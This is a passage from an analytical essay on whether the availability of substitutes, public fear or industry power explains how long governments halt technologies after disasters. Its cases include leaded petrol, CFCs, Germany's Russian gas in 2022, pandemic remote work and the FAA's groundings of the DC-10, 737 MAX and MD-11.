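The size of the effect is uncertain. Controlling for weather, road conditions and longer trends, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 overall. Gigerenzer's method gives about 110 a month for October to December. A critique of Gigerenzer's earlier paper *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* suggests that it may commit the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for a whole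 population. National figures cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

The two-day closure probably caused few road deaths. Deonandan and Backwell (2011), in *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*, found no appreciable change in the rate of road deaths in the 20 days after the attacks, although minor injuries rose. A long closure would have caused more deaths. Air travel fell by about 16 percent on average in late 2001. If extra road deaths rose in proportion to the drop in air travel, a complete halt would have caused between 700 and 2,000 of them a month, though that is surely too high for journeys few people would drive, such as New York to Los Angeles.

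People do not always switch to something more dangerous. After the 2004 Madrid commuter train bombings, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests this is because Spain has less of a car culture and better public transport. In London, however, people used the Underground less after the bombings of July 2005, and *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that bicycle accidents increased.

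These studies support part of the fear explanation, since travelers gave up a safe technology for one more likely to kill them. But they cover travelers' choices rather than government decisions. American road traffic took about a year to return to normal, while the government let flights resume after two days. If public fear had determined the length of the halt, the halt should have lasted much longer.

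### Whether substitutes decide how long a halt lasts

A defender of the substitute view can reply that both halts were short. Stopping flights for a day or two does less harm than the number of cancellations suggests, because many trips can wait, but waiting becomes a worse option each day. By the end of the week in 2010, the flight ban had led to the destruction of more than a million Kenyan roses and had dangerously delayed bone marrow on its way from North American donors to European patients. On this version of the view, fear or blame may start a halt, but officials cannot keep it going for long without a substitute.

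The order in which American flights resumed gives this some support. The hijackers had used airliners, yet airliners were among the first aircraft to return. A week after the attacks, private pilots could fly by visual rules only in Alaska, where many communities have no road out. The two airports still closed to all traffic were Reagan National in Washington and Meigs Field in Chicago, and both cities had larger airports nearby. Delta had moved some of its Reagan National flights to Dulles, also near Washington.

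Each of these facts has another explanation. Airlines could screen their passengers, Alaska is far from the likely targets, and Reagan National is very close to the White House and the Pentagon. The treatment of crop-dusting planes suggests that the perceived threat still took priority. The FAA let them fly again on 14 September, then grounded them two days later because of reports that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals. It let them resume flying on 18 September, outside the busiest airspace. Growers had warned of crop disease and shortages, but only if the grounding lasted for weeks.

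Officials did reopen the airspace quickly while they were still worried. On the morning of 13 September the FAA listed fewer than 100 airports that met the new security standard, and by mid-afternoon it listed at least 200. Northwest Airlines stopped flying again that evening after security scares. The lack of a substitute may explain the hurry, but so may the airlines' shrinking cash reserves, which the Democratic staff put at about 30 days of expenses.

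The European case fits the reply better. Trains and ferries had not improved much by 20 April, and the volcano went on erupting until late May, but officials raised the amount of ash they would accept. They closed parts of the airspace again in May, then loosened the rules further. Still, the airlines' losses grew along with the number of stranded passengers, so an explanation based on incumbents' political power predicts the same result.

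### The problem of circularity and a fair test

The substitute view becomes impossible to disprove if waiting out a short halt counts as a substitute, because every halt then has one. The same problem arises with the requirement that a working substitute impose only a burden people will accept, if that is judged by how long they put up with the halt. Europe's trains would then count as a working substitute on 16 April 2010, because the halt continued, but not on 20 April, because it ended, even though they were the same trains.

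The political explanations have the same problem. An industry's strong allies can't explain why it escaped a halt if the escape is the only evidence that it had them.

A fair test would therefore measure the substitute from records made before the decision. For air travel, these records could cover spare seats on trains and ferries, travel times on the same routes, and fares. The researcher would also need to decide in advance what share of the service a substitute must provide to count as supplying "most" of it, and for how long. Measures of the industry's political strength, such as party positions or the number of jobs it provides, should date from before the disaster.

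The suspected danger also has to be similar, but it differed between the two airspace closures. Officials in September 2001 feared that other hijackers were already in the air, while officials in 2010 faced a slow-moving cloud that had hurt no one. Two countries with the same type of reactor and similar earthquake risk would make a better comparison, if only one could easily replace the reactors' electricity.

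A study also has to include cases in which officials did nothing. Between 1935 and 2003, 102 aircraft flew into volcanic ash dense enough to endanger them, and none of those encounters led to an airspace closure on the scale of the one in 2010. A study limited to famous halts would leave these cases out, so it could show that halts happen without substitutes, but not whether a substitute makes a halt more likely.

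No published dataset appears to meet all of these conditions. Bernardi and colleagues come closest, because they compare how 12 countries responded to one accident, including countries that changed little. But they rely on news reports, opinion surveys, legislation and editorials, which are good sources on politics but not on spare generating capacity. They also study changes in policy, and a government can change its nuclear policy without shutting a reactor. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tried to separate the effect of Fukushima from other influences on national plans, which is useful for the same comparison, but it too studied plans rather than actual halts.

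Adding a measure of generating capacity to the political data would not fully separate the two explanations. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* re-examines an earlier model of how opinion shifted in more than 20 countries. Of the objective factors in that model, only a country's dependence on nuclear power explained much of the shift. If people's fear of a technology depends partly on how much they need it, a lack of substitutes may affect a government's decision through public opinion, even when ministers never discuss alternatives.

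## The view that stopping brings the substitute into being

The explanations based on substitutes and on politics both rest on the assumption that the supply of substitutes is fixed when officials decide whether to halt a technology. A third view is that the decision changes the supply. Mirex, for example, had no replacement ready until after the agreement to phase it out. If substitutes usually arise this way, an official who insists on having one before ordering a halt may wait forever.

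### Why warnings that nothing else will do can mislead

The people who know most about whether a product could be replaced usually make it or depend on it, and they lose money if it could. Officials seldom have the staff to check these people's claims. The tests for alternatives in chemicals law have the same weakness, because much of the evidence comes from companies that want to keep using the chemical.

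The warnings can also be sincere, because an engineer asked whether a factory could run without some input thinks of that factory as it stands. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, call it a "micro-to-macro fallacy" to conclude from one factory's rigidity that the whole economy is just as rigid. A glassmaker may be unable to switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but its customers can buy glass from abroad.

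Price also keeps substitutes off the market. While the original product is legal and cheap, a company that develops a more expensive replacement has nobody to sell it to. A halt that people expect to last gives that company customers. So the lack of a substitute is partly a result of leaving the technology in use.

This changes when a halt is worthwhile. Take again a service worth $100 million a day and an expected harm of $40 million a day. If a substitute covers only 30 percent of the service, a halt costs $70 million a day and looks like a mistake. But if the halt itself raises that share to 80 percent after 30 days, the daily cost falls to $20 million. The average cost over 75 days is then $40 million a day, which equals the expected harm. Any longer halt is worthwhile, even though officials who measured the substitute only on the first day would have rejected it.

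However, some substitutes that follow a halt existed before it. Some of these were already on sale, and others had few users.

### Leaded petrol, 1924 to 1926

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to fuel made an engine quieter and more powerful, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. The company rushed the mixture to market under the name Ethyl. In 1924, workers died in violent delirium after accidents at the refineries that made the additive. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the toll at hundreds poisoned and at least 17 dead.

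The Ethyl company then suspended sales in May 1925 while the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, had a committee study the danger. Industry executives said that there was no alternative to leaded petrol, a claim that Kovarik (2005) calls false in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, Sunoco and other large companies had already begun to sell high-octane petrol without lead. They made it by cracking, which uses heat to break up heavy oil molecules. General Motors' own researchers had also tried blends of petrol and alcohol.

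The committee reported in 1926 and did not recommend a ban, so Ethyl went back on sale that year. Many of its members thought the study "half baked" and wanted independent testing to continue, but none took place until the 1960s. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) argue in *A 'Gift of God'?* that officials and scientists came under pressure to protect the oil and car industries by playing down the danger. Between 1930 and 1976, 90 percent of American petrol contained lead.

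So the industry's claim was at least partly a bargaining position. But the case gives little support to the idea that stopping creates a substitute, because the alternatives predated the halt and lost ground after it. A refiner had little reason to invest in lead-free petrol unless it expected lead to stay off the market. The case is also awkward for the substitute view, because workers had died and other fuels existed, yet leaded petrol came back. A defender could answer that the few companies selling cracked petrol could not yet supply the whole country. That may be true, but the executives had made the much stronger claim that no alternative existed.

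### CFCs before and after the Montreal Protocol

CFCs were the standard coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, and manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, which made more than half of the American supply, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. But it also warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces what the company said and did over the next two decades.

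The move away from CFCs began with aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out nonessential aerosol uses. A DuPont spokesman complained that the schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products." A supplier who says there is no substitute may mean that it has none to sell. The lack of a replacement was more of a problem for DuPont than for consumers, because American aerosol makers switched to propellants that contained no chlorine.

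For refrigeration the difficulty was greater. DuPont's work on alternatives rose and fell with the prospect of regulation:

| Period | Prospect of regulation | DuPont's work on alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1970s | US limits on aerosols, with talk of extending them | Its scientists identify several replacements, all too toxic or too expensive |
| Early 1980s | Lower estimates of ozone loss and a Reagan administration opposed to wider rules | It withdraws funding from the research |
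| 1986 | Alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole, found in 1985 | It comes out in favor of international limits on CFCs |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol requires production to fall by half by 2000 | It supports the treaty |
| March 1988 | New evidence of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere | It announces a complete phase-out |
| 1989 to 1991 | Treaty parties agree in 1990 to end production by 2000 | It files 20 patents, then sells its first new coolants |

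DuPont said that the market, rather than company policy, had ended the research. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." Greenpeace's account, *Du Pont*, says that the company stopped because it knew the Reagan administration would not press it. The two explanations are compatible, because customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs were legal, and the new administration made it likely that CFCs would stay legal.

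The substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs. But the coolant was only a small part of a refrigerator's cost, so buyers could afford the more expensive chemical once everyone had to use it. The old CFC business had become only marginally profitable, and DuPont expected higher margins on the replacements, which few rivals could make. Maxwell and Briscoe think this prospect did much to change the company's position. This suggests that an incumbent's opinion of a substitute depends partly on who will own it.

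Whether the substitutes came before or after the treaty depends on what counts as a substitute. Chemists had identified candidates about a decade before the treaty, and Maxwell and Briscoe say this helped make the switch feasible. By the time of the negotiations, industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. But the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports that in March 1988, six months after the treaty, company officials said replacements for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were still at least five years away. The first ones arrived sooner. ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* dates the patents to the end of 1989 and the first products to 1991, and by the end of 1994 DuPont was making eight coolant blends for cars, supermarkets and homes.

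Some users found alternatives without waiting for DuPont. Electronics companies had cleaned circuit boards with another CFC, and DuPont planned to sell them a replacement. They switched instead to water-based cleaning or to methods that needed no cleaning, which eliminated the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. "The writing was on the wall," one company's environmental manager explained. The Scientist's *Scientists Rise To The Challenge Of Ridding The Globe Of CFCs* describes a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories who was working on the problem because of the deadline.

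CFCs are therefore good evidence that regulation can turn a possible substitute in the laboratory into a product, but we can learn little from them about a sudden halt, because the treaty gave producers more than a decade to make the first large cuts. If governments had stopped all production in September 1987, much of the world's cooling equipment would have had no suitable new coolant for several years.

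The pressure also produced some imperfect replacements. DuPont told Congress in 1990 that it needed HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, as a transitional product. Congress limited them anyway, and within a year DuPont accepted rules on the worst of them. Carmakers chose the coolant HFC-134a, which doesn't damage the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas.

### The German gas debate of 2022

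When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by ship. The government had to decide whether to stop buying Russian gas. The resulting dispute was about halting a fuel supply rather than a technology, and it followed an invasion rather than an accident.

On 7 March a group of economists estimated the cost of an immediate stop. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, put it at between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP, less than the 4.5 percent that Germany had lost in the first year of the pandemic. Their main model covered 40 countries and 30 industries, but a single equation shows the reasoning. It is the standard production formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

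Y = [α^(1/σ) · G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is the economy's output, G is gas, and X is everything else that goes into production, such as labor and machines. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and α is gas's share of spending, which was about 1 percent. If X stays the same and only a fraction g of the usual gas is left, the formula reduces to

output as a fraction of normal = [α · g^(−k) + (1−α)]^(−1/k), where k = (1−σ)/σ.

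If gas falls by 20 percent, g is 0.8. With an elasticity of 0.05, k is 19 and g^(−k) is about 69. Gas has a weight of only 1 percent, so it adds 0.69 to the sum, and everything else adds 0.99. The total of 1.68, raised to the power −1/19, is 0.973, so output falls by 2.7 percent. With an elasticity of 0.02, k is 49 and g^(−k) is about 56,000. Gas then adds about 560 to the sum, far more than the 0.99 from everything else, and output falls by 12 percent.

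Because the elasticity is in the exponent, a change too small to notice in a factory can determine whether the forecast is a mild recession or a collapse. At an elasticity of zero, losing a fifth of the gas leaves a fifth of the workers and machines idle, even if the gas costs very little. If firms have even slight flexibility, they can move the remaining gas to its most important uses and spend a little more on substitutes.

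Moll and colleagues give several of the results for a 20 percent cut, and the same formula yields the others:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output loss if gas falls 20% | If gas falls 30% | If gas falls 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 23% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The table also shows that at an elasticity of 0.05, a 20 percent cut is bearable, but a 40 percent cut does almost nine times the damage. Bachmann and colleagues argued on the policy site VoxEU that an elasticity of zero is implausible even in the short run. They were very likely right, but an elasticity above zero does not by itself make every cut bearable.

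Industry leaders expected much worse economic damage. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemicals company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" The head of an industry-funded research institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. Studies funded by business associations and trade unions forecast output losses of 6 to about 12 percent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the use of the economists' mathematical models irresponsible, and Germany continued to buy Russian gas.

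BASF's managers were calmer on a call with investors in April 2022, four weeks after the interview. They said the company could cut its gas use by up to half without stopping production. This does not strictly contradict the catastrophe described to newspaper readers, since a plant that can run on half its gas might still close if it gets less. But the interview did not include the more useful figure that investors were given.

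### What happened when the gas stopped

Russia cut gas deliveries from June 2022 and ended direct pipeline flows on 31 August. Germany's GDP still grew by almost 2 percent over 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll and colleagues estimate that from July 2022 to March 2023 Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Extra gas from other countries replaced 33 percent of usual consumption and lower use saved another 20 percent, so Germany could still add gas to storage.

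Industry used 26 percent less gas, and households and small businesses used 17 percent less. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by nearly 20 percent, but the damage did not spread down the supply chain as many had feared. BASF cut its output of ammonia, which takes much gas to make, and imported it from its plants abroad, including those in the United States.

Moll and Schularick had both helped write the March estimate, so they were assessing their own forecast. Their critics dispute whether Germany escaped a disaster and what prevented one.

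ZEW's *Possible saving effects, weather, and risk factors influence gas supply* reports a discussion in which Klaus Müller, head of the federal agency that regulates the gas network, said Europe had no gas shortage because the winter was mild. Temperature data only modestly support his explanation. The winter averaged 2.9°C, slightly colder than the previous four. Moll and colleagues calculate that mild weather throughout 2022 explains less than 13 percent of that year's savings.

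Weather matters more to their further claim that Germany could have managed without Russian gas from 1 April. Storage held 160 terawatt-hours at the end of the winter. They subtract the 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas that arrived after 1 April, which leaves 60, or about a quarter of capacity. But by their figures, a year as cold as 2021 would have added 61 terawatt-hours to demand, so an early halt could have emptied the stores unless people saved still more gas, as they probably would have. The claim is reasonable in hindsight, but nobody could have known in March how cold the winter would be.

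Imports are a stronger objection. In a comment published with the paper, the economist James Hamilton points out that Germany had been sending much of its gas on to its neighbors. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic meters a month, but it also exported far less, so its net loss was only about 2 billion. He concludes that the harm to Germany was limited mainly because it did not have to adjust alone. The formula supports this conclusion. With an elasticity of 0.05, output would have fallen by about a quarter if consumption had fallen by the full 41 percent.

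Krebs and Weber (2025), in *The Green Transformation and the Costs of Market Fundamentalism*, accept that Germany replaced the gas but deny that the market deserves the credit. They note that the government bought gas at almost any price and avoided an immediate embargo. But most of the gas already existed, which matters more than who bought it when asking whether stopping produces a substitute. Norway supplied nearly half of the extra imports. The crisis did lead Germany to build its first terminals for liquefied gas, which it had refused to do before the war, but the first opened only in mid-December and the new terminals supplied just 3 percent of usual consumption that winter.

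The cost is also in dispute. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*, compares actual GDP with what leading institutes had forecast in the spring of 2022 and finds a loss of 4.3 percent over a year, above the top of the March range but far below 12 percent. Krebs had a stake too, because he had written one of the most pessimistic studies, for a trade union federation. His figure covers everything that followed the invasion, including uncertainty and rising interest rates, and it relies on a forecast of a strong post-pandemic recovery that might never have come. But a crisis can be costly even when growth is near zero. Real wages fell by 4 percent in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950, and the bill for imported energy nearly doubled to €137 billion.

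Hamilton also criticizes the formula itself, because it assumes that all workers and machines stay in use, which rules out the idle factories and unemployment that define a recession. Moll and colleagues agree that leaving out the effect of weaker consumer spending was probably the biggest gap in the March estimate.

The forecasts of collapse were wrong, and the companies that made them had reason to exaggerate. But other suppliers also sold gas, so losing Russia's was more like halting one product than a whole technology. The episode is much weaker evidence of what Germany would have done without any gas.

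### Remote work in 2020

Remote work was available as a substitute for office work for years before many people used it. In 2019 about 6 percent of American workers usually worked from home, according to the Census Bureau, although fast internet and video calls were already common. In March 2020 governments began closing offices to slow the spread of COVID-19. They halted a way of working rather than a technology, but employers faced the same problem of replacing it at once.

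The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in spring 2020 that 37 percent of US jobs could be done entirely at home. They used surveys of what each occupation involves to rule out jobs that require, for example, working outdoors or operating vehicles. Actual remote work was close to that level in May 2020, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 35 percent of employed people had worked remotely because of the pandemic at some point in the previous four weeks. The figures are not quite comparable, because the survey counted people who worked at home only part of the time and left out those who had always done so. Millions of people had also lost their jobs and were no longer counted among the employed.

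Hardly anyone had to invent anything to make remote work possible. Employers had the equipment or could buy it, and they had held back mostly out of habit and doubt about whether staff would get their work done. A survey of managers in 2019 would probably have underestimated how much work could be done remotely. This is good evidence that unused substitutes are easy to overlook.

For most jobs, however, the halt produced no substitute, and governments responded with exemptions. In March 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency published a list of essential workers, including those in health care, energy and food production, and many states used it to decide who could keep going to work. Meatpacking was the hardest case because workers stand close together on the line and cannot do the job from home. Outbreaks had closed several large plants by late April, when the chairman of Tyson Foods warned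 in newspaper advertisements that the food supply chain was breaking. Two days later, to keep the plants running, President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry in emergencies. By the end of May, 23 states had reported about 16,000 infections and 86 deaths among meat and poultry workers.

Here too the warning may have been partly a bargaining tactic. A House subcommittee that later investigated the industry concluded that meat companies had little basis for predicting a shortage. The country had other food, and slower lines with more space between workers would still have produced some meat. But officials had to decide within days, and the companies had most of the information.

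### Days for some replacements, years for others

Office workers replaced their commute within days or weeks. Germany needed almost ten months from the invasion to open its first gas terminal, and DuPont took about three years from its phase-out announcement to sell its first new coolants. Replacement was quick when people already made or owned the substitute and only had to use it more, and slow when the substitute had to be built or tested to make sure it was no worse than the old product.

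Stocks and advance notice can cover the wait for a substitute. Germany had gas in storage and a summer of low demand before the next winter, and the Montreal Protocol let factories keep making CFCs while chemists worked on replacements. A phase-out date gives companies much the same reason to invest in substitutes as an immediate halt, without the gap in supply. After a disaster, though, the danger may be too urgent for a phase-out, and some services cannot be stored.

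Companies also have to believe that the halt will last. If a shortage forces a government to lift the halt early, companies developing a substitute lose the customers they were counting on, so a halt can fail before its substitute arrives. Such cases rarely appear among the success stories, because nobody finds out what companies would have developed if the halt had lasted.

The view is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep a halt in place than for getting through its first week. Dialysis patients in February 2008 needed heparin within days. If APP had been unable to make more, a new blood thinner in 2011 would have come too late for them.

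## The test from aircraft and spacecraft

Aircraft allow a fairer test than most technologies, because the FAA has grounded some types and let others keep flying under repair orders, using much the same legal powers. The size of each fleet before the decision is also on record. Crewed spacecraft provide fewer cases, but their substitutes vary more, from a second capsule ready to launch to none.

### The 737 MAX in 2019

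A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

China grounded the type on 11 March. Dozens of other regulators followed, including the European Union's. New Zealand, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates were among those that followed on 13 March (Fortune, 2019), as was Canada. The United States grounded it a few hours after Canada, by which time some 40 other countries had barred the aircraft (Miller and Gillies, Associated Press, 2019).

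The FAA had spent those three days defending the MAX. Some of its own engineers wanted to ground it sooner, according to a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). Senior officials told the reviewers they had wanted more detailed data first, and emails from those days support them, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. That data arrived on 13 March, with new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite tracking of the flight.

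Dependence on the MAX doesn't explain which country grounded it first. China acted first and the United States last, but they had about the same number of jets to replace. Chinese airlines had taken about 20 percent of the 387 delivered, and three American airlines had 74, or 19 percent. A better explanation for the two-day American delay is that the FAA had certified the aircraft and Boeing was an American company, though the FAA's habit of waiting for data could also account for it.

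Airlines could easily replace the MAX at first. It made up about 3 percent of the main American airlines' fleet, according to BloombergQuint's *Boeing’s Grounded 737 Max*, and airlines covered its flights with their other aircraft or leased ones. Southwest, the largest American operator, was cancelling about 130 flights a day. The shortage then grew because Boeing kept building 42 jets a month that it could not deliver. By October 2019 more than 300 of them were parked at its sites, so airlines were missing nearly twice as many aircraft as in March.

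The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, until November 2020, when Boeing had finished changes to the software and pilot training that regulators would accept. If a shortage of substitutes had forced the FAA to lift the grounding, it should have done so in the busy summer of 2019. By November 2020, the pandemic had reduced air travel so much that airlines had hundreds of spare aircraft.

The five months between the crashes are harder for the substitute view to explain. Airlines could have replaced the MAX at least as easily in November 2018, when fewer were in service. Yet the FAA responded to the Lion Air crash only with an emergency directive telling pilots how to handle the fault. That December, the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. After the second crash, the evidence of danger was stronger,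 and officials could perhaps expect more blame if there were a third.

### The DC-10 in 1979

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing on take-off from Chicago. The crash killed 271 people on board and two on the ground. Two judges then publicly weighed the harm a halt would cause, within two days of each other.

The FAA grounded the 138 American DC-10s three days after the crash, but only until airlines had inspected them, and most were soon flying again. A passengers' association asked a federal court to ground the planes until the agency knew why the engine had come off. Judge George Hart refused on 4 June because the effect on travelers would be "absolutely tremendous," according to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*, an official history of the FAA (Kraus, 2023). The next day Judge Aubrey Robinson ordered the grounding. He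 reasoned that "all the airlines lose is money," while passengers could suffer irreparable damage, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

Both judges were estimating the harm from grounding the same fleet in the same week, but they disagreed about who would be harmed. Hart thought travelers would be stranded, while Robinson seems to have assumed they would find other seats.

Robinson suspended his order that evening, and overnight the FAA learned of cracks in aircraft that had already passed inspection. Investigators had blamed earlier cracks on a shortcut in which mechanics removed the engine and pylon together with a forklift, but these aircraft had not been serviced that way. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, grounded the whole fleet on 6 June. He had resisted a halt for days and gave way when the evidence of danger grew, although the available substitutes had stayed the same.

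Other aircraft were adequate substitutes, but the switch was disruptive. Some 41 airlines around the world normally carried 60,000 passengers a day on DC-10s, and they lost an estimated $5 million a day during the grounding. Time describes confusion and long delays as travelers looked for seats. In Ask the Pilot's *Memorial Day*, an airline pilot who was then a boy in Boston remembers United replacing its DC-10 with a 747, Lufthansa using 707s and Swissair using DC-8s.

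European governments had also grounded their DC-10s, but they ended the grounding sooner. On 12 June the European Civil Aviation Conference called the continued American halt "irresponsible and frivolous," citing financial losses. Six days later its members voted to resume flights with stricter inspections, and the FAA let those aircraft fly over the United States but not land there. American DC-10s stayed grounded for 37 days, until 13 July.

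Europe's early return of the DC-10 to service seems to reflect pressure to keep flights running, since the pylon was under the same suspicion on both sides of the Atlantic. But that pressure came from airlines losing money, so it is equally good evidence for the power of incumbents. Competition may also have mattered. British Airways had no DC-10s, and The Press' *Airlines with DC10s cut their advertising* (1979) described the British government as unlikely to hurry to help the cut-price rivals that flew them.

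### The older 737 and the size of its fleet

In contrast to these groundings, 737s kept flying after two fatal crashes in the 1990s. One crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, and another near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, concluded that a jammed valve had probably swung the rudder hard to one side. Its 1999 report listed 112 rudder incidents on 737s over two decades, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999).

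The FAA never grounded the Boeing 737. Lopez and Learmount describe nine repair orders that followed a design review. At the time, 2,830 of the aircraft were flying, 1,037 of them in the United States. *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that with a deadline approaching in 1999, only about half the fleet had received the most important repair. In September 2000 the FAA ordered a new rudder control system, with refits to start in 2003. The NTSB's chairman, James Hall, was still calling the existing system an "unacceptable risk to the travelling public," Aerospace Online (2000) reported.

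Some people at the time said the 737 escaped grounding because its fleet was so large. AVweb's *How Safe Is the Boeing 737?*, an opinion piece by a flight instructor, argues that the FAA would have grounded a small private plane with the same fault, but that the economic impact of grounding the most popular airliner was "simply unthinkable." The trade magazine Flight International rejected this explanation in an editorial on FlightGlobal that compared the 737 with Concorde, which Britain and France had grounded after the crash near Paris in July 2000. Only 13 Concordes were left, against about 3,500 737s, and the editorial accepted that grounding the 737 would be cataclysmic for air transport. But it held that the real difference was risk, since Concorde had suffered one fatal accident in 76,000 flights, while the rudder fault had caused one in every 37.5 million flights.

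These are commentators' opinions. FAA officials do not appear to have publicly given fleet size as a reason for letting the 737 fly at the time. Officials and Boeing defended the decision by citing the aircraft's safety record and the repairs already under way.

The rule for when halting pays supports the magazine. Doubling a fleet doubles both the daily chance of a crash and the value of the service, so the comparison can be made for a single flight. Suppose a fatal crash does $2 billion of harm and a flight is worth $20,000:

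| Aircraft | Fatal crashes from the fault | Expected harm per flight | Share a substitute must cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older 737 (rudder) | 1 in 37.5 million flights | $53 | more than 99.7% |
| 737 MAX (software) | about 1 in 250,000 flights | $8,000 | more than 60% |

The figure for the MAX assumes that it had made roughly half a million flights by March 2019, and two crashes are too few for a precise rate. Even so, its risk was about 150 times higher than the older 737's. Halting the older 737 would have been a mistake unless other aircraft could replace almost every seat, which would have been hard even for a small fleet.

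Fleet size still matters to the rule because a large fleet is harder to replace, but the 737 rudder case doesn't test this. A test would require a dominant airliner with a danger like the MAX's. Fleet size probably did affect the remedy, since refitting more than 3,000 aircraft takes years, and the FAA accepted up to six more years of flights with a rudder system it had agreed to replace.

### The 737 MAX 9 in 2024

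On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died, and the aircraft landed safely in Portland, Oregon.

Alaska grounded all 65 of its MAX 9s that night. The next day, the FAA made the grounding mandatory for about 171 aircraft (*Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024). The agency expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, but it rejected Boeing's first inspection instructions and then demanded data from 40 trial inspections. Flights resumed after about three weeks.

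The MAX 9 made up roughly a fifth of Alaska's fleet, so the airline had far more to lose from a grounding than most airlines had in 2019. Its managers stopped flying the aircraft before anyone ordered them to, but they expected to finish the inspections in a few days. Flightradar24's *The 737-9 MAX grounding* reproduces the airline's statement from that night. A company may accept a large gap in its service if it expects the gap to be short.

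In 2024 the FAA took one day to ground an aircraft model that had killed nobody, after taking three days in 2019 to ground one that had killed 346 people. Other aircraft were available both times. The cause was easier to see in 2024, because a panel was missing and airlines soon found loose bolts on other planes of the same model. But the agency had also spent five years answering for its earlier delay, so blame could explain the faster decision at least as well.

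### The MD-11 in 2025 and 2026

The MD-11 is a later version of the DC-10, and one failed in much the same way on 4 November 2025, when a UPS cargo flight lost its left engine and pylon on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people. Boeing, which had inherited the design, recommended that operators stop flying the MD-11. UPS and FedEx grounded theirs late on 7 November, and the FAA made the grounding mandatory the next day, according to FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*. The FAA later extended the order to the few remaining DC-10s.

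The MD-11 made up a small share of the UPS and FedEx fleets, as OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025) noted, but the halt came just before the holiday rush. FedEx had been flying 28 of them and hired outside trucks and aircraft to carry the freight. Air Data News' *FedEx expects MD-11 fleet return by end of May 2026* puts the extra cost at $25 million for November and an expected $150 million for December, which is more than $5 million per grounded aircraft in December alone. The hired trucks and aircraft were a workable substitute, but an expensive one while demand was high.

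UPS retired its MD-11s in January 2026. In April, the congressman for Louisville, McGarvey (2026), asked the FAA to ground the aircraft permanently. FedEx kept its fleet, replaced a part in the engine mounting under a procedure that Boeing developed and the FAA approved, and resumed flights in May. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* says the company plans to fly the MD-11 until 2032. The FAA treated both fleets alike, so UPS itself chose to give up the aircraft.

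The closest comparison in aviation is between the groundings of the DC-10 in 1979 and the MD-11 in 2025. The aircraft had the same regulator, related designs and nearly the same failure. Passengers depended on the DC-10, and the FAA first let it fly again after brief inspections, then halted it fully for 37 days. As the substitute view predicts, the halt was longer for the MD-11, which carried parcels, some of which could go by truck. It was grounded continuously for six months.

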